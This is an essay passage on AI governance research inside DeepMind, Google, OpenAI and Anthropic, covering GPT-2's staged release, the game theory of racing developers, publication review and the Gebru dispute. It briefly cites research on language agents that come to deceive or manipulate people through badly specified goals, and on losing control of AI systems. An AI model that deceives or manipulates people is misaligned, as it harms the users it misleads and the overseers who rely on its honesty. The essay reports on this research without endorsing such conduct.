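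SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit expected to publish its first papers in 2018. Over the next few years, DeepMind's researchers covered several of the themes in some depth, including human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the company, argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. The argument applies both to present-day chatbots and to far more powerful successors. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) focused more on the present and used the history of colonialism to criticise practices such as testing unfinished systems on people in poorer countries.

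The theme of AI risk is easiest to assess from a classification of harms that DeepMind published in December 2021. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks from systems that generate text and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Stereotypes; worse performance in some languages |
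| Information hazards | 3 | Leaking or correctly guessing private facts |
| Misinformation | 3 | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Disinformation; fraud; code for cyberattacks; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | Excessive trust in a humanlike system; manipulation of users |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Lower job quality; energy use |

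The list has no entry for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or for people losing control of one, and it does not treat mass death as a separate category. It overlaps with the catastrophic risk agenda in places, since it includes large-scale surveillance and censorship, as well as cyberattacks that could grow more dangerous as models improve.

Weidinger and colleagues left out loss of control, and a division of labour between DeepMind's ethics and technical safety teams explains this better than censorship does. They did not omit it simply because it had not happened, since they included other risks that they only anticipated. DeepMind researchers had also already published on the subject. *Alignment of Language Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, appeared in March 2021 and described how a language system could come to deceive or manipulate people because its designers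 had specified its goal badly. Weidinger and Gabriel were co-authors of both papers.

That division still affected governance research. A reader using the classification to decide which language-model risks needed rules would have found privacy, bias and fraud on the list, but would have had to look for loss of control in the technical literature. The paper therefore probably reinforced the focus on responsible deployment, even though its authors also worked on the other agenda.

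### What became of the unit

The unit lost its early leaders, and its work seems to have moved partly into policy and partly into internal advice. Suleyman, who had spoken for the unit at its launch, left DeepMind for Google at the end of 2019. An undated Jesus College, Cambridge profile, *Verity Harding*, describes Harding as on secondment from DeepMind after heading its Policy and Partnerships team, "a research and engagement unit she founded". The profile gives that team almost the same purpose as Ethics & Society, which suggests that DeepMind had renamed the unit or merged it into a policy team. By early 2024, a University of Cambridge profile, also titled *Verity Harding*, described her decade at Google's parent company as over, and she was directing a project on AI and geopolitics at the university.

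Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), a directory entry, marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. DeepMind also used the name for an internal team. Its undated job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, sought someone to help its life sciences researchers consider the later effects of their projects and to write ethical guidelines with them. In 2017, Quartz had seen no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. Such internal advice may have improved the company's decisions more than another journal article would have, but it adds to governance research only when the company publishes it.

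DeepMind hired separately for long-term questions. In 2021 Allan Dafoe, who had written the 2018 Oxford research agenda, left the leadership of GovAI to head a DeepMind group on long-term strategy and governance. The group's best-known early paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), co-written by Dafoe, proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and for any tendency to use those abilities to cause harm.

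DeepMind funded governance research on catastrophic risk, but not all of that research was an addition to the field, since Dafoe had already been studying the subject at Oxford. GovAI continued under Ben Garfinkel after Dafoe left, and DeepMind's group gave researchers in the field a second place to work.

Several years later, the company still handled the two kinds of risk separately. In slides from September 2024, Google DeepMind (2024), as the company was by then called, described two councils that worked closely together. One checked research and projects against Google's AI principles. The other dealt with extreme risks from powerful future systems, and the company was now willing to name its leader, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

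### The 2026 transfer

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the team had roughly 90 people and would move in early September. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation. Earlier in August, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a major restructuring after model delays and several prominent departures.

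The coverage does not trace this team back to the 2017 unit. The team was more than three times the size DeepMind had planned for that unit. It worked on both agendas, testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, some team members feared that the move would compromise their independence and their ability to detect threats. They expected less access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and thought this could stop them from asking the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

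Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president in charge of the team, said that its work would not change, that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and that Google would continue to support publishing the team's research externally (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*).

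These reports came out before the transfer, so they don't establish whether the fears or the assurances proved right. Outsiders could check the promise on publishing by counting papers, but would find it much harder to tell whether the team still saw new models early enough to influence them. In 2017 the Nuffield Council had objected that ethicists inside DeepMind would be too close to the company. In 2026 the staff faced a move away from the engineers whose models they tested and toward the colleagues who argued Google's case to governments.

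## Policy research teams inside AI companies

At OpenAI and Anthropic, policy researchers worked alongside engineers, and the two groups often wrote papers together. The companies paid these researchers salaries, which give an employer more control over research than a grant gives a funder. A manager can change an employee's research question at short notice, whereas a scholar with a grant has an agreed topic and end date, and may have another funder to approach.

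There is little public record of how OpenAI's managers and researchers chose research subjects, but the subjects closely followed the company's own decisions. Staff wrote about whether to publish a language model while OpenAI was deciding whether to publish one, and about misuse by customers once it had them. The arrangement had advantages for research, since staff could test models that outsiders couldn't access, and colleagues planning a launch had a reason to read the results.

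### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI treated policy analysis as part of its purpose before it had anything to sell. In April 2018, its strategy and communications director told Congress that the nonprofit worked toward its goal through technical research and analysis of AI's impacts (Clark, 2018). Clark's own topics were ethics, jobs, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress.

The charter that OpenAI published the same month focused much more on catastrophic risk. OpenAI warned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

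In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that shared its values and was close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it instead. This was an unusual promise for a developer, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI would judge whether a rival had good values and was close enough, and would work out the details case by case. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An independent researcher might have wanted to leave that question open.

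Donors were still paying for this work. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 through 2019, the year it set up its profit-making arm, described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's promise to stop competing lasted longer, but the company left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn.

### The staged release of GPT-2

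OpenAI faced its first hard decision about publication with GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore first released a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI knew that some other groups could reproduce the full model, but hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss what to do about such systems.

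Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described the four steps that followed, the last of which ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates to 5 November:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The larger versions carried too much risk of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many groups could already build something similar |
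| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, and several groups had copied GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Still little sign of misuse, and only slightly more convincing than the August model |

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger models with four academic research groups. One studied how terrorists and extremists might use the models, another studied bias, and a third tried to detect machine-written text. The fourth, at Cornell, tested whether readers believed such text. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist probably would.

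Detecting AI-written text also looked difficult. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while the accuracy of existing methods was in the low to mid 90s. A detector that is 95% accurate on human writing would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 human-written articles.

By November 2019, the Cornell group had scored the credibility of three GPT-2 models out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model released in May got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model released in August got 6.72, and the full model got 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain over the August model as a reason to release the full one. That comparison made sense for this decision because the August model was already public. But the gain over the May model was more than four times as large. If a developer always compares a new model with its last release and keeps each step small enough, the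 comparison will favour release every time.

The policy staff also watched public forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. They found some discussion, mostly among people with little technical skill, and it had died down by mid-May. They acknowledged that they couldn't observe skilled groups such as state propaganda agencies. The lack of visible misuse is therefore hard to interpret. The delay may have worked, the model may never have been very dangerous, or the most capable users may have kept quiet.

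Many researchers objected as soon as OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative academic reaction, in which critics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected posts by researchers including Anima Anandkumar, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its work.

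The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made a more careful case. It objected that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model while academics could not, but it did not insist that withholding the model was wrong. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer and waits for a repair before publishing, because no manufacturer could repair the public's willingness to believe fake news. EFF was not convinced that any single research organisation could objectively assess the policy effects of its own work.

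The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to start considering misuse before releasing models.

OpenAI answered part of EFF's complaint by bringing in the four outside groups and publishing a much longer analysis, but it still chose the groups and set the terms of access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because outside testers might seem to risk losing that access if they shared unflattering results.

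The experiment most clearly affected other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model, Grover, and Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its own models. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms, work that led to the Partnership's 2021 white paper.

### Why careful companies might cut corners

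In July 2019, three OpenAI researchers published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a general argument about competition. It began with the forces that make most companies keep their products safe: customers who avoid dangerous goods, courts that award damages, and regulators. The researchers expected all three to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and often the developers can't either. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. A company also can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

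Competition makes this worse if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, because testing takes time. The two-company game below illustrates the effect with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

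Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. A can expect 6*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 6*p* if it is careful and 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* + 2 if it cuts corners. Cutting corners is therefore better by 2 units whatever the value of *p*. B reasons the same way, so both cut corners and get 2, when both could have had 6 by being careful. Trust does not help in this version, since a company gains by cutting corners even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

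Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely, and each matches a quantity in the game:

- more trust, which raises *p*;
- a larger shared gain when both are careful (the 6);
- a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival cheats (the 0);
- a smaller prize for cheating a careful rival (the 8);
- a worse result when both cheat (the 2).

Suppose some customers leave a company when they learn it cut corners, which lowers the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 8 to 5. A can now expect 6*p* from being careful and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2 from cutting corners. Being careful is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so A's choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. If the companies also share their safety research, and a careful company that falls behind gets 1 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one-half.

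The three researchers proposed four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals and risks, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the development process to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards or punishing low ones. Punishment could include laws against some kinds of AI development, backed by fines or harsher penalties.

Unlike the voluntary measures, a legal penalty can work in this game without either company having to trust the other. With the original numbers and a fine of 3 units for cutting corners, a company that cuts corners gets 5*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1, which is always less than the 6*p* it gets otherwise. But the fine has to be enforced. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the expected penalty is 1.5 units, and cutting corners is again the better choice.

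Askell and colleagues were wary of regulation, partly because of the difficulty of enforcing it. They called it "particularly tricky to get right" because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies could move abroad, and the law might react too slowly. They also acknowledged that self-regulation has limits. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally thought to have worked better than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and they suggested that this may be because the nuclear body is backed by a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

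The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that being first is worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues acknowledged might be false, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. The other is that the companies themselves would prefer a safer outcome than competition allows, which the researchers believed was true of many. If the researchers were wrong, the companies have no shared problem to solve, and the harm to everyone else is an ordinary case for regulation. It would have been awkward for company employees to start by assuming that companies had no such preference, though they did treat companies as purely profit-seeking for much of the analysis, as a worst case.

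### Checking what developers claim

Trust between rivals, or between companies and the public, is easier to build when someone can check what a developer says. OpenAI staff worked on this problem with a much larger group in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). The paper started from the complaint that companies' ethics principles were non-binding and hard for outsiders to test, which encouraged accusations of ethics-washing. It compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technical checks around an aircraft maker rather than on its publicity.

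They made ten recommendations, in three groups.

The first group of recommendations concerned institutions. One was that a task force work out how to run and fund audits by outsiders. Another was that developers practise red teaming, in which a team attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. Developers were also urged to pay people who discover bias or safety flaws, and to share more information about accidents. The Partnership on AI opened its Incident Database seven months later.

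The second group of recommendations concerned software. One was that standards bodies should require audit trails, which are records of how a system was built and used that investigators could follow after an accident. The others were that developers and funders should support research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its output, and that developers should use training methods that protect private data.

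The last group of proposals concerned hardware. The one most relevant to catastrophic risk was that one or more laboratories should measure precisely how much computing power a single project used, and report whether others could do the same. If that worked, an outsider could check a company's statement about the size of a training run, much as an arms inspector checks a declared stockpile. The report has an appendix on arms control. It also called for more secure chips and for government money to give academics computing power, so that they could test industry's claims themselves.

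Brundage and colleagues described four possible auditing arrangements, from a company that audits itself and publishes some of the results to an independent body with government powers to police and punish. They did not choose among the four, but they wrote that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

### Lessons from customers

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its models through an interface that let outside developers build on them without having a copy. The policy team could now study how customers used the models. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022 with Brundage as first author, reads partly as an assessment of whether the fears of 2019 had come true.

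OpenAI had expected disinformation and designed its rules around it. It caught and stopped hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently as disinformation in the company's risk assessments. Disinformation may have been more common than the detected cases suggest, since a competent propagandist would try not to be noticed.

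OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is one example of research informing a company's decisions. OpenAI first limited how much text the model could produce at a time, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study with longer outputs, which outside researchers could not have done, and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can make a misleading story look popular.

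OpenAI admitted that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic material from its training data as aggressively as it might have. Customers much preferred versions trained to follow instructions, using a method OpenAI had developed for long-term safety reasons. Usage limits meant to stop spam also helped customers control their spending. The company said safety and profit would not always coincide like this, and that it would fund safety and policy research even when they didn't.

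Readers had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI was still exploring how to share statistics on incidents, so nobody outside the company could check the figure of "hundreds" or see which kinds of misuse were growing. SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, an interview with Brundage, covers the safety steps behind each launch. The best test of the team's influence would be a disagreement in which policy staff wanted to stop a launch and managers wanted to go ahead, but neither OpenAI's posts on GPT-2 nor its 2022 lessons describe one.

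In June 2022 OpenAI drew on some of its experience to advise the whole industry in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs. It recommended that providers forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, for instance by filtering content or approving applications before launch. They should also reduce unintended harm by testing models and publishing known weaknesses, and they should work with a wide range of people, share what they learn about misuse, and treat workers well, including those who review disturbing output.

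Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the statement, as did people at CSET and Stanford. Rivals had publicly agreed on a standard, which was a modest example of the cooperation that Askell and colleagues had recommended. But the statement set no deadlines or measurable thresholds and provided no way to check compliance, so it did little to change the companies' incentives. Percy Liang, who led Stanford's centre for research on such models, praised it as a first step but wanted more people from universities and civil society involved, because "the legitimacy of the process" also mattered.

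### Anthropic's early policy research

Former OpenAI staff, including Clark, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's main early policy paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), examined why companies kept building larger models when they couldn't predict what those models would do.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that a model's general improvement is very predictable. As developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, so an investor can estimate roughly how much general improvement a given sum will buy. Particular abilities are much less predictable. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%.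 The researchers compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

Anthropic researchers used the company's own models, of up to 52 billion parameters, to show that language models could acquire a harmful ability nobody had designed them to have. They gave the models descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although its false positive rates were higher for both groups.

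An academic team would have struggled to run this test. The largest free public language models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, while at least ten companies' models had 100 billion or more. Outsiders could often pay to use the larger ones, but only on the companies' terms. Ganguli and colleagues treated this gap as a policy problem and recommended that governments give academics computing power, as the 2020 report had. They also called for more red teaming, better tests, research into sudden jumps in ability, and experiments with new forms of governance. These could include company directors who represent civil society, an outside body that could publicly censure a developer, and "hard regulation", which would turn voluntary practices into standards and laws.

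The paper briefly noted that people had suffered for criticising the deployment of such models, a reference to dismissals elsewhere in the industry.

### Shared topics and shared authors

Most of this work served both agendas:

| Work | Agenda | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Catastrophic risk | Concerned mainly with AGI and a race to build it |
| Solaiman and colleagues on GPT-2 | Both | The harms were fake news and spam, but the release method was meant for more powerful models too |
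| Askell and colleagues | Both | Covered biased court software as well as irreversible disasters |
| Brundage and colleagues | Both | Mostly about privacy, fairness and safety in use, with work on measuring computing power and arms control |
| OpenAI's lessons on misuse | Responsible deployment | Based on customers' behaviour |
| OpenAI's joint practices | Responsible deployment | Advice to companies selling language models |
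| Ganguli and colleagues | Both | Tested for racial bias, but warned that dangerous abilities could appear without notice |

The two works that dealt only with deployment came from OpenAI in 2022, after it had acquired paying customers. This is consistent with the idea that company money influenced research. Brundage's work shows the same change, since he co-wrote both the 2019 paper on races and the 2022 post on spam. But seven texts are a small sample. OpenAI also had information about misuse in 2022 that nobody could have had in 2019, and a researcher with no commercial motive would have wanted to publish it.

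The company teams were closely connected to the institutes that philanthropists funded. Brundage had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining OpenAI. Dafoe and Brian Tse, both affiliated with the institute, commented on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement. Ten of the 2020 report's 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Five were from the Future of Humanity Institute, four from CSET and three from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and others came from Google, Intel and the Partnership on AI. Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of the GPT-2 report, the cooperation paper and Anthropic's paper.

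These ties make it hard to attribute the research to a single type of funding. OpenAI paid some of the 2020 report's authors, and donors paid others. The company probably contributed most by using its position as an AI developer to test unreleased models, observe customers and bring competitors into an agreement.

### Limits on the employer

Policy researchers employed by AI companies have an obvious reason to avoid discussing policies that could put their employer out of business, such as licences that a government could refuse, legal caps on model size, heavy liability for developers, and a halt to AI development.

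Company researchers did discuss regulation, contrary to the simplest form of the suspicion about them. Askell and colleagues discussed legal penalties, the 2020 report considered auditors with government powers, and Ganguli and colleagues called for some voluntary practices to become law. Gillian Hadfield and Clark, who both worked at OpenAI, had proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety results it wants and private regulators compete to design and run the detailed oversight.

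The texts support a narrower suspicion. Their specific proposals were much more detailed about what companies could do voluntarily than about what governments could make them do. Of the ten recommendations in the 2020 report, only the last is addressed directly to government, and it asks for research funding. The GPT-2 announcement asked governments to monitor AI's progress and suggested in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misuse, which would fall mainly on users. Askell and colleagues mentioned outlawing some forms of AI development only in a single line in a list of incentives, although in their own framework a well-enforced penalty could work even between companies that did not trust each other.

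These teams pay even less attention to whether their employer should be building these systems, a question already settled in the charter. Askell and colleagues came closest to reopening it when they wrote that responsible developers must be willing to abandon projects that fail a high standard of safety. Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep building larger models despite the potential for harm, and described this as the situation "we must start from".

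Salaries are one possible explanation for the company teams' doubts about tighter regulation, but there may be others. Open Philanthropy, which sold no AI, also had doubts. Researchers from donor-funded institutes co-authored the 2020 report, although for most of them this did not mean endorsing every part of it. AI systems in 2019 were also weak enough that a detailed licensing law might have seemed premature to anyone.

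OpenAI's position shifted soon afterwards. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI wrote that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It called for public standards for when to stop a training run and proposed giving governments "insight" into the largest runs. This would let governments see what a company was training but would not by itself let them stop it.

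## How companies controlled what their researchers published

Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all practised publication review, an internal check on what employees could release. DeepMind had promised the academics it paid that it would not influence their results, and the Partnership on AI's rules barred its directors from involvement in the findings of individual projects. Google's assurance about its own scientists was weaker, because it told the public only that they had "substantial" freedom, which left room for exceptions.

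### From draft to release

Companies rarely describe their procedures in public. Google's is the best documented, because staff leaked parts of it during a public quarrel in 2020. The main sources are Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) and an email from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

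1. Before starting on certain subjects, researchers consulted Google's legal, policy and public relations teams.
2. The authors wrote a draft and submitted it for internal review, two weeks before they needed an answer.
3. Reviewers looked for trade secrets and other problems, including weak scholarship.
4. The reviewers asked for changes, which could mean a gentler adjective or the loss of a whole argument. The authors revised, argued or gave up.
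5. Google approved the paper for submission to a journal or conference, or refused.

Peer review by outside experts normally came after all this, so those experts saw only the version that Google had passed.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

The first step began in June 2020, three employees told Reuters. It applied to software that analyses faces or feelings, to systems that sort people by race, gender or political affiliation, and to any study of bias in Google's own services. The list also included dozens of other subjects, among them China, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, location data and systems that recommend content. Google told staff that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", all of which even an accurate paper can raise.

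Google also stepped in late, when papers were nearly ready. Reuters found three whose authors it had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light:

| Subject | In the draft | In the published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; a mention of Google-owned YouTube | Such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content; no Google products |
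| Understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes that Google Translate was making | The authors used Google Translate, and their method included fixing inaccurate translations |
| Private data leaking from AI models | How the leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The leaks, without the legal risks |

The change to the translation paper was small, since a careful reader could still learn that the software made errors. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the paper on leaks kept its main finding, that a model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The published version omitted the researchers' opinion that the company's methods might be illegal, which was the part a regulator would most want to read. Google's lawyers may have cut it for the ordinary reason that a plaintiff could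 quote it.

The paper on recommendation changed most. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The published version also did not credit the Google researchers, and Reuters could not establish why.

Google declined to comment on the report. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, told Reuters that blocking suitable research on grounds unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers also believed that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Reporters confirmed that three papers had been altered, a small number for a company with more than 1,000 research projects, but there may have been others.

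### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Timnit Gebru, the other leader of the Ethical AI team, had helped write a well-known 2018 study that found facial recognition far less accurate on dark-skinned women than on white men. In 2020 she and colleagues inside and outside Google wrote a paper that discussed the racial bias large language models pick up and the energy needed to train them. Its title compared the models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them. Google was already using a large language model in parts of its search results, as Fortune (2020) noted.

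Gebru gave her account in an email to an internal group of colleagues. She had told the policy and public relations teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months those teams only asked for updates. A week before her holiday, her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who objected and to what, and learned that her manager could read her a confidential document of criticisms but that she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, and Google repeated the order.

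According to Dean, the authors shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a team from several departments then judged it below Google's standard. In the team's view, the paper criticised the environmental impact of large models but ignored later work on much more efficient ones, and it raised the problem of bias without covering recent research on reducing it. He wrote that the authors had received feedback explaining the decision, and that Google had approved dozens of their earlier papers.

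The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The policy team could have known about the project for months and still have received the finished paper a day before the deadline. Both sides also accept that someone at Google had approved the paper before senior managers ordered its withdrawal. Dean wrote this himself, and Information Age reported the same claim from a group of dissenting staff. The two sides disagree mainly about the second review, which Dean described as the regular process happening late and Gebru saw as an order from people who would not identify themselves or discuss their objections.

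The two sides also disagree about how Gebru's job ended. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if they were not met, she would agree on a leaving date. According to Dean, the conditions included being given the names of everyone the managers had consulted. Google treated this as a resignation and made it immediate. It told her, in a message quoted by NDTV, that parts of her email to the internal group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". In that email she had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them. Gebru said she was fired. Even on Google's account, the company chose the date and gave her conduct as a reason for it, so her departure is hard to describe as only a resignation.

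More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). VentureBeat (2020) reported that some academics refused to review Google's papers until it changed its position. Google was then the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences. Early in 2021, after an internal investigation, Dean set out a plan to clarify how Google approved papers. NDTV reported his view that the existing process had too many intersecting parts. The paper itself appeared at an academic conference that March, so it had met outside reviewers' standards, though Dean's criticisms of its coverage could still have been fair.

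### Research on the company's own products

A company can promote responsible deployment as a general theme while resisting research on the systems it has deployed. Dean counted more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly that Google's researchers had published in the previous year, yet Google's list of sensitive topics covered studies of bias in its own search engine. Publishing such a study carries more risk for a company than publishing a general method for measuring bias.

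This complicates the charge that company money pulled researchers toward deployment and away from catastrophic risk. The paper that Google's managers tried to withdraw was about bias and energy use, both present harms. None of the sensitive topics that Reuters named was about people losing control of AI. A paper on a hypothetical future system need not criticise any product, so Google's rules may even have made catastrophic risk easier to write about, at least until an author proposed limits that would have applied to Google. Companies more likely pushed researchers toward general statements and away from their employer's conduct, whichever kind of risk they studied.

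The wider company had no blanket ban. In December 2021 DeepMind published Weidinger and colleagues' classification of harms, which covered stereotypes and energy use. DeepMind's managers may have applied different standards, or the uproar over Gebru may have made a second refusal too damaging.

### Papers stopped, softened and never started

Publication review can affect research in three ways, and outsiders cannot count any of them well.

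A company can stop its researchers from publishing a paper, and outsiders normally find out only if an author protests, which may lead to the author losing their job. Even then, it is hard to measure what was lost. "Stochastic Parrots" is the most famous paper that a technology company has tried to have withdrawn, and it is publicly available partly because some of its authors did not work for Google. A paper written entirely by employees is much less likely to become public if the company refuses to approve it.

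A company can also soften a paper. An outsider needs both the draft and the published version to detect this, and Reuters learned what the drafts contained only because insiders helped. Comparing the two versions does not establish the motive, since authors often tone down a claim after a colleague shows them that the evidence is thin.

Researchers may also avoid a question because they expect trouble, which leaves no draft to leak. A scientist who learns that studies of bias in Google's services need clearance from lawyers and publicists may choose another subject, and might honestly say it was more interesting. People who badly want to study such questions may not apply to work there.

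Publicly known cases of interference can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory's researchers have ten ideas for papers about their employer's products and drop six because they expect objections. They write the other four, and company reviewers refuse one, soften two and pass one unchanged. Outsiders see the three published papers and hear of the refused one only if its authors protest. Even then, they might conclude that the company interfered with one paper in four, when it affected nine of the ten ideas. But counting every dropped idea would overstate the company's influence if researchers had dropped most of the six because the ideas were dull.

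Comparing counts of what company researchers and academics published can reveal the combined effect of these controls, but can't separate it from the effect of whom the company hired.

### The case for review

Companies have good reasons to review papers before release. For example, a paper can reveal an expensive new training method to competitors. Google checked papers for trade secrets as part of its standard review long before it had a list of sensitive topics.

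Security is a better reason to control publication from the public's point of view. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and the Partnership on AI later asked researchers to consider malicious uses before publishing. Keeping a recipe for a pathogen out of a laboratory's papers requires some form of publication review.

Review can also help colleagues catch mistakes and keep a company's name from giving a weak study credibility it doesn't deserve. Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and helped write several versions of its publication rules, said in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that some publishing limits are reasonable in industry.

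Legitimate review and suppression can produce the same refusal letter, so the outcome of a single case says little. Four facts about the process would say more:

- whether the company had written the rule before it saw the paper;
- whether scientists and security staff made the decision, or lawyers and publicists did;
- whether the authors received the objections in writing and could answer them;
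- whether reviewers held flattering papers to the same standard.

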